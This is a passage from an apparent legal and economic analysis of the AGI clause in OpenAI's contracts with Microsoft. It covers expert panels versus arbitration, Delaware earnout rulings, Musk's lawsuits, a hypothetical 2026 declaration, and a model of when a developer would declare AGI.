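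A remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a few months after the clause ended shows why the form of a declaration matters. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told reporters, "I think we're there", and said he would leave it to readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He gave no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, Microsoft could have asked whether the remark counted as a declaration and so lifted the compute thresholds on its own work. A drafter can prevent this question by recognising only a written board resolution that names the system and reaches the other party by formal notice.

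The Decoder reported that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it in a joint podcast. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it would not have helped a panel that had to apply the contract's definition.

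On its earnings call the day after the deal, Microsoft told investors that the revenue share, the exclusive IP rights and Azure's API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". If this reflects the contract, OpenAI would have had to make payments for about five years at most if the panel never met, although the joint statement seemed to set no limit.

### Expert determination and arbitration

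Two companies that want a private decision can choose between an arbitrator and an expert. An arbitrator works much like a judge, hearing evidence and legal argument from both sides and deciding who owes what. In an expert determination, a specialist answers a defined technical question. Accountants often do this after the sale of a company, when the buyer and seller disagree about a figure that affects the price.

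Delaware's Court of Chancery explained the difference between an expert and an arbitrator in *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018). A merger agreement sent certain disputes to an accounting firm acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator, and the court enforced that choice. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that an expert normally has authority over a specific factual matter in their field, while an arbitrator can also rule on legal claims.

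The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the same approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma* (2023). A former director claimed stock options under an agreement that sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of the company's own board, and the courts required him to go to that committee first. An "expert" can therefore be an insider if the parties agree, so a drafter who wants an independent expert has to write that requirement into the contract.

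OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish which procedure they had chosen, but a panel of experts that "verifies" something sounds more like expert determination. If so, and if Delaware law applied, the scope of the panel's authority would have caused trouble. Experts can test whether a system does better than accountants on a set of tasks, which is a question of fact. But a court would normally decide whether "economically valuable work" includes bricklaying, because that is a question about the contract's meaning, unless the parties had given it to the panel. As the earlier worked example showed, the answer to the question of meaning can determine the answer to the factual one. The drafter should settle questions of meaning in the definition or authorise the panel to interpret it.

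Arbitrators in large commercial cases usually give written reasons, because the parties ask for them or the rules require them. Experts may give only their answer unless the contract requires more. A bare "yes" is quick and hard to challenge, but the losing side cannot tell whether the experts counted physical work or treated ties as wins. With billions of dollars at stake, a written report explaining how the experts read each term and what they tested is worth paying for.

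Courts review arbitration awards and expert determinations under different rules. US federal law allows a judge to set aside an arbitration award on a few grounds, such as corruption, evident bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers. Under the Delaware approach, an expert determination falls outside that law, and its finality depends mainly on the contract. If the contract makes it final and binding, a judge will generally uphold the technical finding unless there was fraud or bad faith, or the expert answered a question the parties had not assigned. The parties can also agree to wider review, such as review for obvious errors.

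For AGI clauses, a mixed procedure is probably best. Technical experts would test the system and report what it can do, while a lawyer on the panel, or a separate arbitrator, would decide what the clause means. This is slower than using experts alone, but it leaves less for a court to reopen.

### Design choices for a panel

Usually, each side chooses one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose the third. Each company then trusts at least one member, but the first two may act as advocates and leave the decision to the third. An outside institution could appoint all three, which would make the panel more neutral, but it would have to find people who understand the most advanced AI and have no recent financial ties (pay, research funding or shares) to either company or its competitors. The only way to fill the seats may be to relax these limits for past work and require full disclosure.

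A standing panel has an advantage over one appointed after a declaration because its members can follow the company's systems over several years and agree on methods before they know which side those methods will favour. They would need pay and confidential access, and they might become friendly with the company they visit most. Fixed three-year terms, with one member leaving each year, would reduce that risk while keeping people who know the earlier systems.

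The evidence the panel sees may matter more than who sits on it. If OpenAI could choose what to submit, it could send its best benchmark results and leave out the failures. A panel without agreed criteria would have the same problem as the AGI Society, which had to assess Brockman's claim by comparing Astra with tests that various researchers had proposed. The panel's choice of tests would largely decide the result, so the contract should list the starting tests and let the panel add its own.

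OpenAI could legitimately withhold some material, since model weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets and a competitor might benefit from a leak. The experts could do most of their testing on OpenAI's premises without copying anything. If OpenAI wanted the system to qualify as AGI but still refused a reasonable request, the panel could assume that the missing evidence would count against the claim. When a company is resisting a finding of AGI, the panel should instead be able to assume that the evidence it withholds would support that finding.

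While the panel deliberates, the contract can keep the old rights in force, suspend them or set disputed money aside. Keeping them in force protects Microsoft from a false declaration but also pays it for every day of delay. At OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, a 20 percent share would be worth about $22 million a day. Suspending the payments gives OpenAI a reason to make a weak declaration and then cooperate slowly. An escrow account, in which a neutral party holds the money until the decision, removes most of the benefit of delay for both companies. Escrow cannot do this for research methods, because nobody can take back what Microsoft's engineers have learned, so a short deadline is more useful for those.

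A panel that can only verify a declaration of AGI has nothing to do if nobody makes one. Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process. Most of the consequences favoured OpenAI, which gave it a reason to declare AGI, but it might have preferred not to, for example to avoid new regulation or questions about its promise to assist a safer rival. Microsoft might have wanted a finding of AGI to escape the compute thresholds.

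The contract could let either company request a review, perhaps once a year and at its own expense if it loses. Alternatively, the panel could examine the best system every January without a request. An annual review makes the decision routine and reduces what a company can gain by staying silent, but it costs the most and requires the developer to show outsiders its unreleased models. The companies would find it harder to accept a panel that could act whenever it liked, since neither could predict when its rights might change.

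### A hypothetical declaration from September to December 2026

Suppose the October 2025 terms had stayed in force and OpenAI's board had followed Brockman's remark with a formal declaration. Suppose also that the contract required a standing panel of three to decide within 12 weeks, using the procedure below. The panel, the deadline and the procedure are invented.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect or difficulty |
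|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI's board declares that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and notifies Microsoft | The compute thresholds end; the revenue share and research rights continue |
| 22 September | OpenAI submits its evidence and gives the panel access to the model | Last day to challenge a panel member |
| 6 October | Microsoft replies that "work" includes physical work | OpenAI answers that a contract about software means computer work |
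| 20 October | The panel decides what "work" means | If the contract does not allow this, a court has to decide and the 12 weeks stop running |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra while testing continues | The panel keeps testing the system named in the declaration |
| 1 December | The panel issues its decision and reasons | About $1.8 billion of revenue share has built up since the declaration |

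If the panel approves the declaration, the revenue share and research rights end. The contract must specify when, because the $1.8 billion belongs to OpenAI if they end on 8 September and to Microsoft if they end on 1 December.

On the public evidence, the panel would probably reject the declaration. Microsoft would keep its payments, but the compute thresholds would already have ended with the declaration, and Microsoft might have used the 12 weeks to train a model larger than they allowed. The published terms do not cover whether the thresholds would return or what Microsoft could do with that model.

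OpenAI could also declare AGI again on 2 December, this time naming GPT-6.2 Astra. A six-month waiting period would stop it from repeating the process with every release, but might delay recognition of a real advance. The clause could allow a shorter wait if the panel's chair agreed that the new system was substantially better at the tasks the first one had failed.

The panel might miss its deadline because one member has resigned and the other two disagree. The contract could then treat the declaration as rejected, which protects Microsoft, or as approved, which protects OpenAI. Because no company should gain billions of dollars from a resignation, appointing a substitute member in advance is better than either default.

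### The case for each decision-maker

The argument for letting a nonprofit board declare AGI is that AGI was supposed to serve people who had not signed the contract. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". Directors who believed a system was too powerful for commercial use could act without asking an investor or waiting three months for experts. An outside panel might apply the contract correctly and still endanger the mission, for instance by ruling that a dangerous system fell just short of AGI because it could not do physical work.

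That argument was strongest under the earlier terms, when AGI fell outside Microsoft's licence. After October 2025, Microsoft was to receive post-AGI models anyway, and the nonprofit had other ways to protect the mission. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the for-profit company as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its safety committee can stop a release without calling the model AGI. The nonprofit would also benefit financially if a declaration ended payments to Microsoft, because it held 26 percent of the for-profit company after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. Its directors could disregard that interest, but Microsoft had no reason to rely on them to do so.

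Microsoft had good reason to want a check, since it had put in more than $13 billion and the board could have reduced its rights by a vote in which Microsoft took no part. Casey said that nonprofits such as the Hershey Trust wholly own their businesses and so have no outside shareholder to object, whereas OpenAI's mission could conflict directly with Microsoft's interest in profit. An investor in that position will want either a neutral decision-maker or a much better price. The panel would have given Microsoft a neutral decision-maker without giving it a veto, so it was a fairer solution than the consent right over sufficient AGI.

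The public has an interest in accurate statements about AGI, since governments, workers and investors may act on them. No government was checking these statements when OpenAI released Astra. In the United States, as The Next Web explains, developers could let agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, but participation was voluntary and they did not need approval. In August, the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models, but only once they were on the market. Independent experts with access to OpenAI's systems could have supplied evidence that nobody else had.

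A panel that two companies appoint works for them. It would answer the question in their contract, and they could keep its reasons secret. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued in VentureBeat that debating who should declare AGI lends credibility to the idea that AGI is possible. That objection has less force against a contract, because two companies can make payments depend on AGI whatever outsiders think of the concept. Secrecy is the more serious problem, and the companies could largely solve it by agreeing in advance to publish the panel's members, its tests and its decision with trade secrets removed.

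## Taking a disputed declaration to court

No judge has decided whether an AI system is AGI. Elon Musk asked for such a ruling in 2024 but withdrew the request, and his later trial against OpenAI was about something else. The best guide to how a court would treat an AGI clause is a group of Delaware cases about medical products, in which judges had to decide whether a company had met a vaguely worded technical goal.

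### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies in San Francisco's Superior Court on 29 February 2024. In his *Complaint* (2024), he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secret project that Reuters had reported on, and on other models in development, as well as an injunction to put these rulings into effect.

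Musk argued that the licence covered only pre-AGI technology and that GPT-4 was already AGI. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Microsoft's own researchers had also written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was Musk's best evidence, because its researchers worked for Microsoft, which would lose rights if he won. But the paper called GPT-4 an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI, which OpenAI could have quoted in its defense. The exam results were weaker evidence, since passing the bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer. Musk claimed only that GPT-4 was superior to humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at *most* such work,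 so he had not quite alleged that GPT-4 met it.

Musk also had to explain why a judge should decide the question, since he accepted that the contract left it to OpenAI's nonprofit board. He argued that Altman and Microsoft had hand-picked the new directors after November 2023, and that those directors had "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. That was a reason to distrust the board, but it did not give the court authority to decide in the board's place. A judge who agreed with him might instead have ordered independent directors to consider the question.

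Musk was not a party to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. He based his right to sue on a "Founding Agreement" with Altman and Brockman, which he pieced together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He did not sue Microsoft, although courts are reluctant to decide what a contract means when one of its parties is absent. The licence he cited dated from September 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. The two companies replaced their main agreements twice between then and GPT-4's release in March 2023.

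OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Its main defence was that it had never made a founding agreement with Musk. If the court had accepted this, the case would have ended without any discussion of what GPT-4 could do. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued again in federal court that August and later added Microsoft as a defendant. By the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he was accusing OpenAI of unjust enrichment and of breaching a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for the donor's intended purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to Capital Brief, he wanted more than $180 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The jury could have decided these claims without deciding whether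 any model was AGI.

AGI still came up throughout the trial because it is part of OpenAI's mission. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports, and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) had allowed the AI researcher Stuart Russell to testify for Musk about AI's power, its risks and companies' incentives to pursue AGI, but excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had not offered an opinion on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

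On 18 May the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and Capital Brief reports that the jury found he had known about the conduct since 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day.

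Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. Winning the appeal would only revive his claims about the charity.

The verdict cannot help anyone in a later dispute about AGI. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. A finding binds the parties in another case only if the first court actually decided the point, so neither OpenAI nor Musk could cite the case as proof that GPT-4 was or was not AGI.

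### How judges read a vague technical milestone

Company sales often include earnouts, which are milestone payments like those for experimental drugs. Earnouts resemble AGI clauses because a lot of money can depend on a few technical words. Many lawsuits over earnouts are in Delaware. The law that governs an AGI clause depends on what its parties chose, so Delaware's rules only illustrate how a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft might have gone.

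In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought a start-up called Syntimmune for $400 million, plus up to $800 million if its antibody drug reached eight milestones. The first, worth $130 million, was a successful early trial, which the contract defined by five criteria. During the negotiations, Syntimmune employees wrote that the draft "looks like a lawyer trying to define something that he does not understand". Alexion later refused to pay, and the sellers' representative sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, had to interpret two of the five criteria.

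Zurn began with the contract's plain meaning. Patients' bodies can produce antibodies against a drug, and one criterion required that these have no meaningful effect "as evidenced by total IgG reduction". IgG is the type of antibody the drug was supposed to reduce. Alexion wanted her to consider other safety data as well, but she refused because the contract named only one measure. She agreed that it was not an obvious way to measure everything the criterion covered, but held that the parties were bound by what they had written.

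The other criterion, that the trial data support "weekly or less frequent" injections in long-term studies, was ambiguous. The sellers argued that it concerned only how often patients would need the drug, while Alexion argued that the data also had to show that the drug was ready for a long-term study. Zurn found both readings reasonable, so she looked at the negotiations for evidence of what the parties had meant. Alexion had repeatedly tried to add a requirement that the drug be ready for later trials, and Syntimmune had kept rejecting it. Alexion would have had little need to add the requirement if it had believed the contract already included it. The sellers met their burden of proving that their reading was more likely than not to be right.

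Alexion had also promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" for seven years to reach the milestones, but it dropped the drug in December 2021, soon after AstraZeneca bought Alexion and started looking for savings. Zurn found that this broke the promise. Nobody could know whether the drug would have reached the other seven milestones, so in a second decision, Zurn (2025) multiplied each payment by the probability that Alexion would have had to make it, adjusted for the time value of money, and awarded $180.9 million.

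A larger case limited how far a judge can go in repairing a contract. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion up front, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots passed certain regulatory steps. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) reports that the robots passed none of them. Fortis Advisors sued for the sellers and won over $1 billion at trial. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in January 2026, according to *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* by Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026).

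The exception was a $300 million award for the first milestone, described in Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026). The contract tied this payment to one kind of regulatory clearance, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then stopped allowing that kind of clearance for the robot's first use. The trial judge ruled that Johnson & Johnson should have sought a more demanding kind instead. She relied on the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that Delaware law adds to every contract. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), Justice LeGrow disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term for it.

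| Dispute | What had to happen | Finding | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexion, first milestone | An early trial meets five criteria | The trial met them | $130 million |
| Alexion, other milestones | Later trials, approvals and $1 billion in annual sales | Alexion wrongly stopped trying | $180.9 million |
| Fortis, first milestone | One kind of FDA clearance for a robot | No implied duty to seek another kind | $300 million award reversed |
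| Fortis, remaining claims | Further regulatory steps | Johnson & Johnson broke its promise of efforts and committed fraud | About $811 million in the final judgment |

The last figure comes from Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers. Buyers sometimes win too, and Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026) reports one such decision from March 2026.

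### Applying these rules to the definition of AGI

A Delaware judge would start with the words of the 2019 definition. If she thought "work" plainly included physical work, OpenAI would lose that point regardless of any evidence of what its negotiators had meant. A California judge would be more open to such evidence, because courts there consider it provisionally before deciding whether the words are ambiguous.

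If the judge found the word ambiguous, she would want to see drafts and emails from 2019. For example, if OpenAI had proposed "computer-based work" and Microsoft had struck out "computer-based", OpenAI would have the same problem as Alexion. But the companies probably copied the definition from OpenAI's Charter, so they may never have negotiated it. In that case the judge would have less evidence than Zurn had, and would have to rely more on the ordinary meaning of the words.

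The burden of proof might then decide the case. Microsoft would usually have to prove that OpenAI had broken the contract. If Microsoft sued for unpaid revenue share, however, a court might well make OpenAI prove that AGI had ended its duty to pay. In many lawsuits the burden makes little difference, because the evidence clearly favours one side. But tests of AI on paid work give such different results that a judge could find the evidence evenly balanced, in which case the side with the burden loses. A contract can avoid uncertainty about the burden by stating who has to prove what.

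Judges can handle technical evidence. Zurn heard seven days of testimony, much of it about immunology, and had more than 3,400 exhibits. But both sides in her case agreed that the results of one clinical trial mattered and argued about what they meant. In an AGI case, the parties would first have to argue about which tests mattered.

### If OpenAI declared AGI too early

Suppose the 2023 terms had stayed in force and OpenAI's board had declared in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Suppose OpenAI had then refused to license the model to Microsoft and stopped sharing revenue from it.

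Microsoft could sue because it is a party to the contract, but a customer who lost access to the model through Microsoft probably could not. Outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and commercial contracts often rule this out.

The judge would first have to decide whether the board's view was final. If the contract required only good faith, as press reports suggest, Microsoft would look for signs that the directors did not believe their own declaration, such as messages about how much money it would save or recent statements to investors that AGI was still years away. If the contract instead required the system to *be* AGI, honest belief would not be enough, and the judge would have to apply the definition herself. (Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have done most of this work.)

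OpenAI's ordinary documents could matter a lot in either case. In August 2022, Alexion issued a report finding that antibodies had "no impact" on the drug's behaviour, a phrase that closely matched the contract's wording. In May 2023, after the sellers had sued, it reissued the report with only that phrase changed, to "no reduction". Zurn noticed the change and still ruled for the sellers. OpenAI would likewise find it hard to retract a launch page that described a model as falling short of human workers.

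Before the trial, Microsoft could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep things as they are. US courts generally grant one only if the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. They also consider how much the order would harm the other side.

Microsoft probably could not get an injunction over the revenue share, because OpenAI could pay it later with interest. It would have a better chance of getting one to protect its access to the model, since its losses would be hard to calculate if its rivals had Astra and it did not. A judge would be more willing to stop OpenAI from giving Amazon an exclusive licence than to make it hand the model to Microsoft, which nobody could fully undo if OpenAI later won. The judge could also require Microsoft to post a bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. The parties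 can improve the odds of an injunction by agreeing in the contract that a loss of access would cause irreparable harm. Delaware courts often accept such clauses.

### If OpenAI refused to declare AGI

A refusal to declare AGI is harder to challenge in court than a declaration. Under the 2023 terms, neither company would have had a reason to sue, because OpenAI would have chosen to stay silent and Microsoft would have kept its rights. Musk saw this problem in 2024, when he compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away. But he was an outsider and could not have stopped the two companies from rewriting or deleting the clause, as they eventually did.

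The state attorneys general would be in a stronger position. They could argue that directors who knew they had AGI, and let Microsoft keep it anyway, were misusing a charity's assets. The attorneys general would be enforcing charity law, not the Microsoft contract, so they would have to prove what the directors knew. A reasonable disagreement about the definition would probably be a sufficient defence.

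The October 2025 terms, as published, gave OpenAI no duty to declare AGI, so if Microsoft had wanted a declaration to escape the compute limits, it would have had to rely on the implied covenant of good faith. In *Fortis*, LeGrow recognised that the covenant can require a party to use its discretion reasonably and in good faith, so that it does not defeat the purpose of the deal. But she also held that the covenant cannot supply a protection that the parties could easily have written down. The parties could have foreseen in 2025 that OpenAI might not declare AGI, so OpenAI would probably have won unless Microsoft had found evidence that the directors avoided a vote specifically to keep the limits in place.

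If Microsoft won, the judge could calculate damages as Zurn did. For example, if escaping the limits was worth $2 billion to Microsoft and a declaration would have had a 30 percent chance of surviving the expert panel, Microsoft would receive $600 million, before any adjustment for time. This way, the judge could award damages without deciding whether the system was AGI, but would still need some basis for the 30 percent.

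Microsoft would also have to sue in time, which Musk did not do. Unlike a declaration, a failure to declare has no date, so the companies could disagree by years about when OpenAI should have acted. If the contract lets either party request a declaration in writing, the time limit for suing can start when the other party refuses, or after 30 days without an answer.

### Slow courts and fast models

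The sellers of Syntimmune sued in December 2020, and in August 2026 the judge was still writing to the lawyers about how to calculate interest (Zurn, 2026). If Microsoft had sued over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the case had taken as long, it would have run until the spring of 2032, more than a year after Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods were due to expire.

The dispute over Alexion's first milestone moved faster. The payment was due in October 2022, and Zurn ruled 23 months later. At that speed, a judge would rule on Astra in August 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace it would release about 11 more models before the ruling. Over the same period, a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue would total about $15 billion, even if revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level.

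Courts can try urgent cases quickly. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the Court of Chancery scheduled a trial for October. A dispute about AGI would need more expert evidence, but the companies could agree in advance to ask for a fast trial. Even three months is longer than the time between the two versions of Astra.

Delay harms a claim for access much more than a claim for money. In a claim for money, the judge would ask whether the system was AGI on the day of the declaration, and newer models would not change the answer. The winner would receive what it was owed plus interest. In a claim for access, a licence to a two-year-old model may be worth almost nothing by the time of the ruling. Microsoft could win its case and still get only damages for having spent two years without the technology.

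The judge would also need the old model to test, along with the harness and settings OpenAI used. A developer has little reason to keep them once it moves on to newer models. The contract should require the developer to leave a complete working copy with a neutral custodian on the day anyone declares AGI or formally asks for a declaration.

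## How an AGI clause shapes both sides' conduct before AGI arrives

OpenAI never declared AGI under its contract with Microsoft, but both companies had to plan for the possibility that it would. This gave each of them reasons to bargain, publish and speak differently long before any system came close to meeting the definition of AGI.

### What each side stood to gain or lose

Under the 2023 terms, a declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft would have had no claim to the new system and perhaps no share of the revenue from it. *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* (Landymore) reports that a finding of sufficient AGI would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its computing and much of its money, and Microsoft would have been unlikely to provide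 more of either after losing billions of dollars.

A developer in this position will want other suppliers and investors before it declares AGI. It also has a reason not to publish documents that describe its systems as falling short of AGI. Its partner will want to be hard to replace and to have another source of AI in case the licence ends.

### A simple model of the decision to declare

If money is all that matters, a developer should declare AGI when

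p × G > L + R

Here p is the chance that the declaration survives whatever review the contract or a court provides, and G is what the developer gains if it does. L is the cost of litigation, and R is what the developer loses when its partner withdraws money and goodwill. The developer bears both losses whether or not the declaration survives.

Suppose two hypothetical companies have the same contract and equally good systems. One is young and gets nearly all its capital from its partner, so a dispute with that partner would cost it $15 billion. The other is established and has other backers, so it would lose only $3 billion.

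| Invented figures | Young company | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the declaration stands (G) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance that it stands (p) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected gain (p × G) | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Litigation (L) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Partner's money and goodwill (R) | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Result of declaring | Loses $7.5 billion | Gains $4.5 billion |
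| Lowest chance of success at which declaring pays | 77.5% | 17.5% |

The last row shows that the young company should declare AGI only if it is fairly sure of winning, while the established company would profit on average even with a one-in-five chance. A partner that signs when the developer is small may therefore see no danger in the clause, so it should repeat the calculation with the numbers it expects five years later.

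Waiting also affects whether declaring AGI is worthwhile. Suppose the $20 billion consists of $4 billion a year for the five years left in the contract, and better systems raise the declaration's chance of standing by ten percentage points a year. After one year, the established company's expected gain is still $8 billion (50 percent of $16 billion). After four years it is only $3.2 billion (80 percent of $4 billion), which is less than the $3.5 billion cost of declaring, so the company would do better to let the contract run out.

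The model leaves out damages. If the established company had to pay its partner $5 billion whenever a declaration failed, its average gain would fall from $4.5 billion to $1.5 billion. The model also leaves out the purpose of OpenAI's clause. Directors might declare AGI even at a loss if they thought a system was too dangerous for commercial use.

### The value of a threat that nobody carries out

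The established company can profit from the clause without using it. Suppose its partner would lose the same $20 billion if a declaration stood, and would spend $500 million on lawyers and lose $3 billion of business whether or not it stood. The partner's expected loss from a declaration is then $11.5 billion, while the developer's expected gain is $4.5 billion. Any concession worth between those two amounts leaves both companies better off than a declaration would. If they split the difference, the developer gets $8 billion in lower fees or looser terms without anyone having to decide whether a system is AGI.

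The young company can't credibly threaten to declare AGI if the partner knows that doing so would cost the company $7.5 billion. But the partner may not know this. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company has quietly found other backers and will declare AGI, its expected loss is $2.3 billion, and it should be willing to pay up to that much to remove the clause.

The threat of invoking an AGI clause helps the developer renegotiate an old deal, but it also makes the next one more expensive, because a partner that might lose its rights will invest less or demand better terms for the same money.

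### Reports that OpenAI used the clause to bargain

In October 2024, The New York Times reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI's executives had come to see the clause as "a path to a better contract" (quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*). The newspaper also reported, again citing one person, that Microsoft had agreed to charge OpenAI less for computing under a future contract.

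A threat can lead to a price cut, but most suppliers would also lower their prices for a customer growing as fast as OpenAI was. Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* relays figures from documents that the Times reviewed, which projected computing costs of at least $5.4 billion through the end of 2024 and $37.5 billion a year by 2029.

Three unnamed sources told the Times that some OpenAI employees were complaining that Microsoft did not give them enough computing power. Two unnamed sources said employees were also complaining that Microsoft would be to blame if a rival built AGI first. People who fear losing a race to AGI probably don't think their own company is about to declare it, so if executives did see the clause as leverage in 2024, they were probably thinking of a declaration further in the future.

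Two months later, OpenAI was discussing removing the clause. Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI hoped this would attract future investment. According to Data Center Dynamics, OpenAI wanted data centres that drew five gigawatts of power and could each cost at least $100 billion, and a technology giant might not pay for one if it stood to lose the resulting models.

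The account of the talks comes from press reports, but Altman publicly acknowledged the unforeseen need for capital. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said in a statement quoted by Verdict that the nonprofit's directors wanted the company to be "well-positioned to continue advancing its mission". The directors could have used that goal to justify either keeping the clause or trading it for money.

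The October and December reports are compatible. OpenAI could get something in return for giving up the clause only because Microsoft wanted it gone. But a company that simply needed money would also have been willing to give up the clause, even if it had never thought of it as a threat.

By June 2025, OpenAI looked more like the established company in the example. *OpenAI weighs “nuclear option” of antitrust complaint against Microsoft* (Edwards, 2025) describes how it had gained other suppliers. Microsoft had stopped being its exclusive cloud provider in January, and OpenAI had joined Stargate, a venture intending to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. It was also planning to use Google's cloud. In June, *The Wall Street Journal*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. It also reported the discussions about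 declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent.

The timing fits the model, since OpenAI had less to lose from a quarrel than before. A simpler explanation also fits. AI had become much better at programming, so executives had good reason to discuss whether an excellent coding agent would be AGI, regardless of the contract. No board minutes or named witnesses have confirmed that they planned to declare AGI, and OpenAI went on releasing coding agents without doing so.

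### The unreleased paper on levels of AI capability

OpenAI had a five-level scale of AI progress by July 2024. It ran from chatbots, through systems that can reason and agents that can act, to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compares it to the schemes engineers use for self-driving cars and notes that Google DeepMind researchers had already published their own five-level scale. OpenAI thought it was approaching the second level.

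Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had also drafted a research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", but had not published it. One unnamed source told Wired that people at OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as an obstacle to publication. OpenAI confirmed that the work existed but denied holding it back to protect the partnership.

A detailed scale could have hurt OpenAI in a dispute. If its researchers had placed its models on one of the lower levels, Microsoft could have cited that to argue that directors who declared AGI soon afterwards did not honestly believe their declaration. The scale would also have made it harder to treat a coding agent as AGI, because a reader could see how many levels were above it.

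OpenAI's motive for not publishing the paper is uncertain. Companies abandon many drafts because the work is not good enough or the staff move on to other work. News outlets had also been describing the five levels for almost a year, so withholding the paper could not have hidden the basic idea. Wired's report is good evidence that the paper existed and that someone at OpenAI thought about how it would affect the contract, but weak evidence that the contract was the reason OpenAI did not publish.

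### Microsoft's veto and its insurance

Microsoft also had leverage, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Court exhibits and both companies' public statements confirm that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a public benefit corporation. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had not converted by the end of the year. Landymore puts the figure at $20 billion.

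In the model, the veto raises R, because a partner angry about a declaration can also refuse the restructuring. Adding even $10 billion to the established company's costs brings them to $13.5 billion, well above its expected gain of $8 billion. The $10 billion somewhat overstates the harm, because OpenAI would have kept the shares it was selling if the investors had withdrawn. The veto may therefore explain why OpenAI did not declare AGI in 2025 even though it had found other backers, but the lack of a system that met the definition may also explain it.

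Microsoft could also wait, because it would have kept its existing contract until 2030 if the talks had failed. Landymore, summarising the *Journal*, reports that Microsoft would not approve the conversion unless it got exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. It did not get all of that, since its exclusivity would still have ended at AGI.

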